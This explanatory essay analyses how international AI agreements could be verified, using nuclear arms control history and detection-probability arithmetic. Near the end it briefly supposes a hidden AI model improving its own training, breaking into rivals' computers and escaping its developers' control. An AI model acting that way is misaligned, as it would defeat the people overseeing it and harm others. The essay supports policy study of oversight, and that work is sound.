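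Unlike human researchers, who can think about training methods anywhere, AI agents doing research need chips to run on, and inspectors can count chips. But in a declared data centre the agents' work would look like ordinary inference, and satellites would probably miss an undeclared site with the roughly 4,000 H100s needed to run 10,000 agents.

### Secrecy about centrifuges and lasers

Better methods also made uranium enrichment more efficient. A centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same separative work. At a threefold yearly reduction in training compute, AI developers would achieve a fiftyfold saving in about three and a half years. But even with centrifuges, a bomb still takes about 25 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors can still find specks of it. A better AI training method reduces the compute needed, which is the quantity an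 AI agreement would limit.

Governments tried to keep knowledge of centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on them as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and rebuilt the design from memory at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In 1960 the United States urged West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research, and they did. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had access to centrifuge designs through his work for a Dutch contractor, took them to Pakistan. Secrecy may have delayed the spread of centrifuges, but it did not stop either man from taking the design to another country.

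Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect one uranium isotope more than the other. In 2001 the US government classified parts of a laser process that a private Australian company had developed. In 2000 South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%, without telling the IAEA. South Korea declared the experiments in 2004, and inspectors could then examine the equipment and take samples. If a state admitted to four-year-old experiments with an AI training method, inspectors would have only the researchers' accounts and any files they had kept.

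### Checking on researchers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or improves training across distant sites. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. At Ho's tenfold rate, the compute needed for a given ability would halve in less than four months. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI.

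Inspectors would mainly have to watch people. Barnett describes tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He thinks this could succeed because relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them for a secret project. But China's EUV project hid its progress from the public even though it employed former ASML engineers.

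Publications are easier to check, since companies and small groups publish new methods, including methods for training over slow connections. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But if a treaty stopped such publications everywhere, their absence would no longer help inspectors identify a violator.

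Inspectors could also look at the compute researchers use for experiments. Many short training runs that differ in one setting would suggest someone was comparing methods. But the draft treaty would start monitoring training at 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. To catch runs as small as theirs, inspectors would have to watch very small clusters, many of which do ordinary university or business work.

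Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too. Barnett points out that this is a problem even when no secret programme exists, because rivals still need to confirm that there isn't one. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviews with people become much less useful.

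The rule would also be hard to write. A method that cuts the cost of training a dangerous model may also cut the electricity bill for a hospital's permitted model. Barnett leaves the rule's exact scope open. Some governments would also face legal challenges. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

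Nobody knows how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute requirements. Koopmanschap and Barten call for studies of the question but do not try to answer it. In Tadepalli's central case, reducing the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent self-sustaining progress, but that figure is small only because his estimate is so close to the threshold for such progress. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so even a perfectly effective ban would leave violators with every method known when it began.

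## How much undetected activity an agreement can tolerate

No combination of cameras, satellites and records would find every hidden training run or reveal a better training method that one researcher had described to another. Nuclear agreements never guaranteed complete detection either, and their supporters asked whether the other side could hide enough to matter.

### Adequate verification

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, the US government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for the United States to respond. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the reasoning. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Senate that cheating small enough to escape notice would hardly be worth the political risk to the Soviet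 Union, and that American agencies would detect anything larger before it affected the military balance.

To apply this standard to AI, negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden training run must be to matter, how likely inspectors should be to find one that large, and how soon they should find it.

The tolerable amount can sound alarming. SIPRI discusses a proposed ban on producing fissile material that was considered adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. A violator could then make 1% of the stockpile each year without being reliably caught. SIPRI put that at 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or one tonne of plutonium, and calculated that 1% of the whole stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Using the IAEA's significant quantities, the figure would be fewer than 400. Either number would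 have changed little between countries that already had tens of thousands of warheads. But Brown predicted that a president who called 1,000 secret bombs a year acceptable would be on the front page of the New York Times.

Other American officials wanted a stricter standard. Some regarded even a small breach as evidence of bad faith. Others wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, which no evidence can provide. SIPRI quotes their motto: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification, and rejected the SALT agreements on missiles on the same evidence that had satisfied its three predecessors. SIPRI concluded that arguments about verification are often really disagreements about military doctrine and arms control itself.

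How much undetected activity a government can tolerate depends partly on the alternative. Brown made this point when a senator asked him whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful". For governments, the alternative may be no agreement, or one without any checks. AMC Insights (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight.

### Three inspections or seven

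Science did little to settle the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. The United States had been lowering its demand for months before it reached seven. At the end of 1962, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that Washington had previously insisted on 12 to 20 and had since suggested eight to ten. Better seismology explains only part of the reduction, since officials in Kennedy's own administration disagreed about the number they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

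Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and inspectors chose which ones to investigate at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 37% |
| 7 | 10% | 68% |
| 20 | 29% | 97% |

Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist can fill in such a table, but governments have to choose the row, which is why Daley calls the numbers political.

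Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried to get around the deadlock in April 1963. Their joint letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), raised the idea of a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. Khrushchev instead withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the two sides settled for a ban that left out underground tests.

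The right number also depends on what would deter a violator. SIPRI contrasts a cautious government that demands a 90% chance of detection with the view that even 30% might be enough to deter. In a simple model, a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below

G ÷ (G + L)

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter if the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, but inspectors need a 90% chance if the gain is nine times the loss. SIPRI considers such models far too simple for real decisions because nobody can measure the gain or the loss. Still, the formula explains why two people can agree on every technical fact about detection but disagree on whether it is good enough.

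### Five weak methods together

Inspectors can combine several weak methods into a fairly strong one. If each of five methods has a 30% chance of catching a particular violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 83%.

In practice the detection methods tend to fail together, because a violator who hides carefully makes every method less likely to succeed. Suppose half of all violators are careful and half are careless, and each method still catches 30% of violators on average.

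| Chance that one method catches a careful violator | Chance that it catches a careless one | All five together, on average | All five against a careful violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 69% | 41% |
| 0% | 60% | 49% | 0% |

The last column matters most, since a government that breaks a major treaty will probably be careful.

The chance of detecting a violation in time is lower still. If inspectors have an 83% chance of detecting a training run over a full year, and the detection rate is constant, they have about a 36% chance of catching a 90-day run before it ends. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". By contrast, nuclear inspectors who detect a violation a month late may still be able to recover the plutonium.

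### What false alarms cost

Wide searches also flag innocent sites. If inspectors screened 30,000 small data centres, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts, a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 300 false alarms. If three of the sites were violating the agreement and the method detected all three, about one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

Six teams could check 300 sites in a year if each team visited one site a week, so the number is manageable. The number of sites to check grows if inspectors follow up every alarm from several methods. The table assumes that each method detects 30% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, and that the methods' errors are independent.

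| When inspectors visit a site | Chance of catching a violator | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One method flags it, and no others are in use | 30% | 300 |
| Any of five methods flags it | 83% | 1,470 |
| At least two of five methods flag it | 47% | 29 |

Requiring two alarms is better in both respects than relying on one method. But false alarms can have a common cause too. For example, searches of power records and satellite images might both flag a cold store. The 30,000 sites also include only buildings that people already call data centres, but a shipping container full of chips could stand behind almost any factory.

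The political damage from a false alarm can outweigh the expense of the inspection. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, recalls that inspectors in Iraq took a long time to convince people that the country had no Scud missiles left, even though they had unlimited access and Scuds are large. He recommends that governments learn to treat short-notice inspections as a normal way to resolve doubts, not as accusations. SIPRI was less hopeful, because where governments already distrust each other, a suspicion does some lasting damage even after inspectors resolve it.

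### Informants and intelligence

People can report things that leave no physical trace, such as a new training method or an order to copy a model's weights. They have exposed secret programmes before. For example, an Iranian opposition group revealed the one at Natanz. Accidents can also expose them. Ifft notes that an anthrax leak in the Soviet Union exposed an illegal weapons programme by killing people who lived nearby.

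Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is over 99%. With 50 people it is 39%, and with 10 it is 10%. A government would pick loyal people and threaten them, so the true chances could be much lower.

Informants can also be wrong. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his account to justify invading Iraq in 2003. Inspectors would find it much harder to check a tip about an idea than one about a building, which they could visit.

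Ifft suggests that every state make treaty violations a crime under its own law and publicise the law, since a scientist may not know that a project is illegal. That would help in countries where courts and newspapers can act against the government. Elsewhere, potential informants would need a safe way to reach someone abroad.

### How analysts judge the prospects

Published verdicts on AI verification range from confident to gloomy, partly because they answer different questions.

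Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those already managed in nuclear arms control. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also found that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so a limited inspection system for AI could be a useful start. His conclusion applies to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it depends on secure inspection methods for those chips, which engineers had yet to develop.

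Two years later, Baker and his colleagues described six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Of the three technical layers, one uses security features inside chips, one intercepts data passing between chips, and one measures physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and his colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. The staff-based layers could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. A violator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

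They also warn that a system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre and a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a sensible violator will use a hidden one. A site filled with old, undeclared chips would have none of the new monitoring devices, which would remove much of the protection from the technical layers. If only the three staff-based layers were left, each with a 30% chance of success, together they would catch at most 66% of violations.

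The six layers cover rules on thousands of chips running for several months. In 90 days, 3,200 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the favourable assessment may apply to limits around that level or higher. It does not apply to the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that 320 H100s could reach in the same time.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could already verify that they were pooling AI resources for a shared project. They thought governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could split training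 among small sites with little loss of efficiency. This makes their optimism about known data centres more convincing, but inspectors would still need to know where the chips are.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared chips and tracking of new ones to remain workable as the compute needed for a violation falls. As a last resort, inspectors could have a declared data centre switched off and check that it stayed off. They expect the search for hidden capacity to become intractable first. Tracking all new chips would keep the hidden stock from growing, so inspectors would do most of their searching when an agreement began. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

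AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that on-site inspectors using simple methods could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. This may be true at a declared data centre, but inspectors would have more trouble detecting a run at a data centre they didn't know existed.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns against designing verification around the worst case. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, where they say the main obstacles were political. They also think AI researchers often mix up two models of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while treaties between nuclear powers let each side check limits on the other's weapons. The distinction affects how much cheating is tolerable,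 because one bomb matters a great deal if a country has promised to have none but very little if it is allowed more than a thousand.

| Source | Verdict | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Comparable to problems that nuclear arms control managed | Years of preparation |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Governments could become confident about large-scale AI | Thousands of chips, and devices that engineers have yet to build or test |
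| Harack and colleagues | Data-centre rules probably verifiable within five years, AI weapons only to a limited extent | Inspectors know where the chips are |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Hidden capacity becomes intractable first | How fast the compute needed falls |
| Panda | Avoid planning for the worst case | Political agreement |

The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the favourable ones mostly concern large amounts of computing in known places, and none of these sources describes a reliable way to find a few hundred hidden chips.

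### Whether a small hidden lead could be decisive

Brown's double bind worked because both superpowers had so many weapons that a few more made no difference. In 1990 the United States discovered Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, two years after a treaty with the Soviet Union had banned the type. None of the three countries was a party to the treaty (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The United States had failed to detect the missiles until then, but they had not upset the nuclear balance.

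A hidden AI project could be much larger, in proportion to what an agreement allows, than a small hidden stock of warheads. Ten secret warheads would have been less than 1% of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty permitted each side. Ten thousand hidden H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which is 13 times a limit of 10²⁵ but only about an eighth of a limit of 10²⁷. A strict AI ban therefore resembles the abolition of nuclear weapons more than the Cold War treaties, because even a small violation would give the cheater something nobody else had.

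Those who fear a decisive lead argue that AI could also make a small advantage grow. A hidden model might find better training methods, letting the same chips produce a stronger model. It might help its owner break into rivals' computers or locate their nuclear submarines. Lawfare describes a belief among participants in the AI race that the winner will "rule the world", although its essayists call the race misguided. Even if the belief is wrong, a government that holds it will expect to gain a lot from cheating, so by the formula above its rivals will need a very high chance of detecting it. Daley adds that if a lead could last, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.

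There are good reasons to doubt that a small site could achieve this. A rival with a million H100s in declared data centres has 100 times as many chips as the hidden site, and could match a year of the site's computation in about four days. Actual training would take longer, and the rival might lack the cheater's methods, but it could probably respond within months. The cheater would also need far more chips to use its model across an economy or an army, which would make the project easier to notice. A country whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike would still be dangerous to attack, unless the hidden model had found a way to disable them.

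Compliant countries would keep this ability to catch up if the agreement left their chips in monitored data centres, but would lose much of it if the agreement led them to destroy the chips or dismiss their researchers. Catching up also offers no protection against a model that its own developers cannot control, which is the main danger that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to prevent. Someone who shares that fear has reason to tolerate almost no hidden training, while someone mainly worried about the balance of power can accept more.

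On current evidence, a hidden site with 10,000 chips seems unlikely to give its owner a lasting advantage over rivals with millions. This judgement is uncertain because no one has observed how far AI systems can speed up their own improvement in secret. It would also be less likely to hold if training methods kept improving while compliant countries made no progress.

Rivals would still have to agree that a violation had occurred and act on it. Ifft writes that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of past verification systems, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Daley proposes that governments agree on the consequences in advance, starting with more intrusive inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. According to the Foreign Service Journal, a government that cannot verify an agreement effectively should admit this, but may still sign if it judges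 the agreement to be in its interest.
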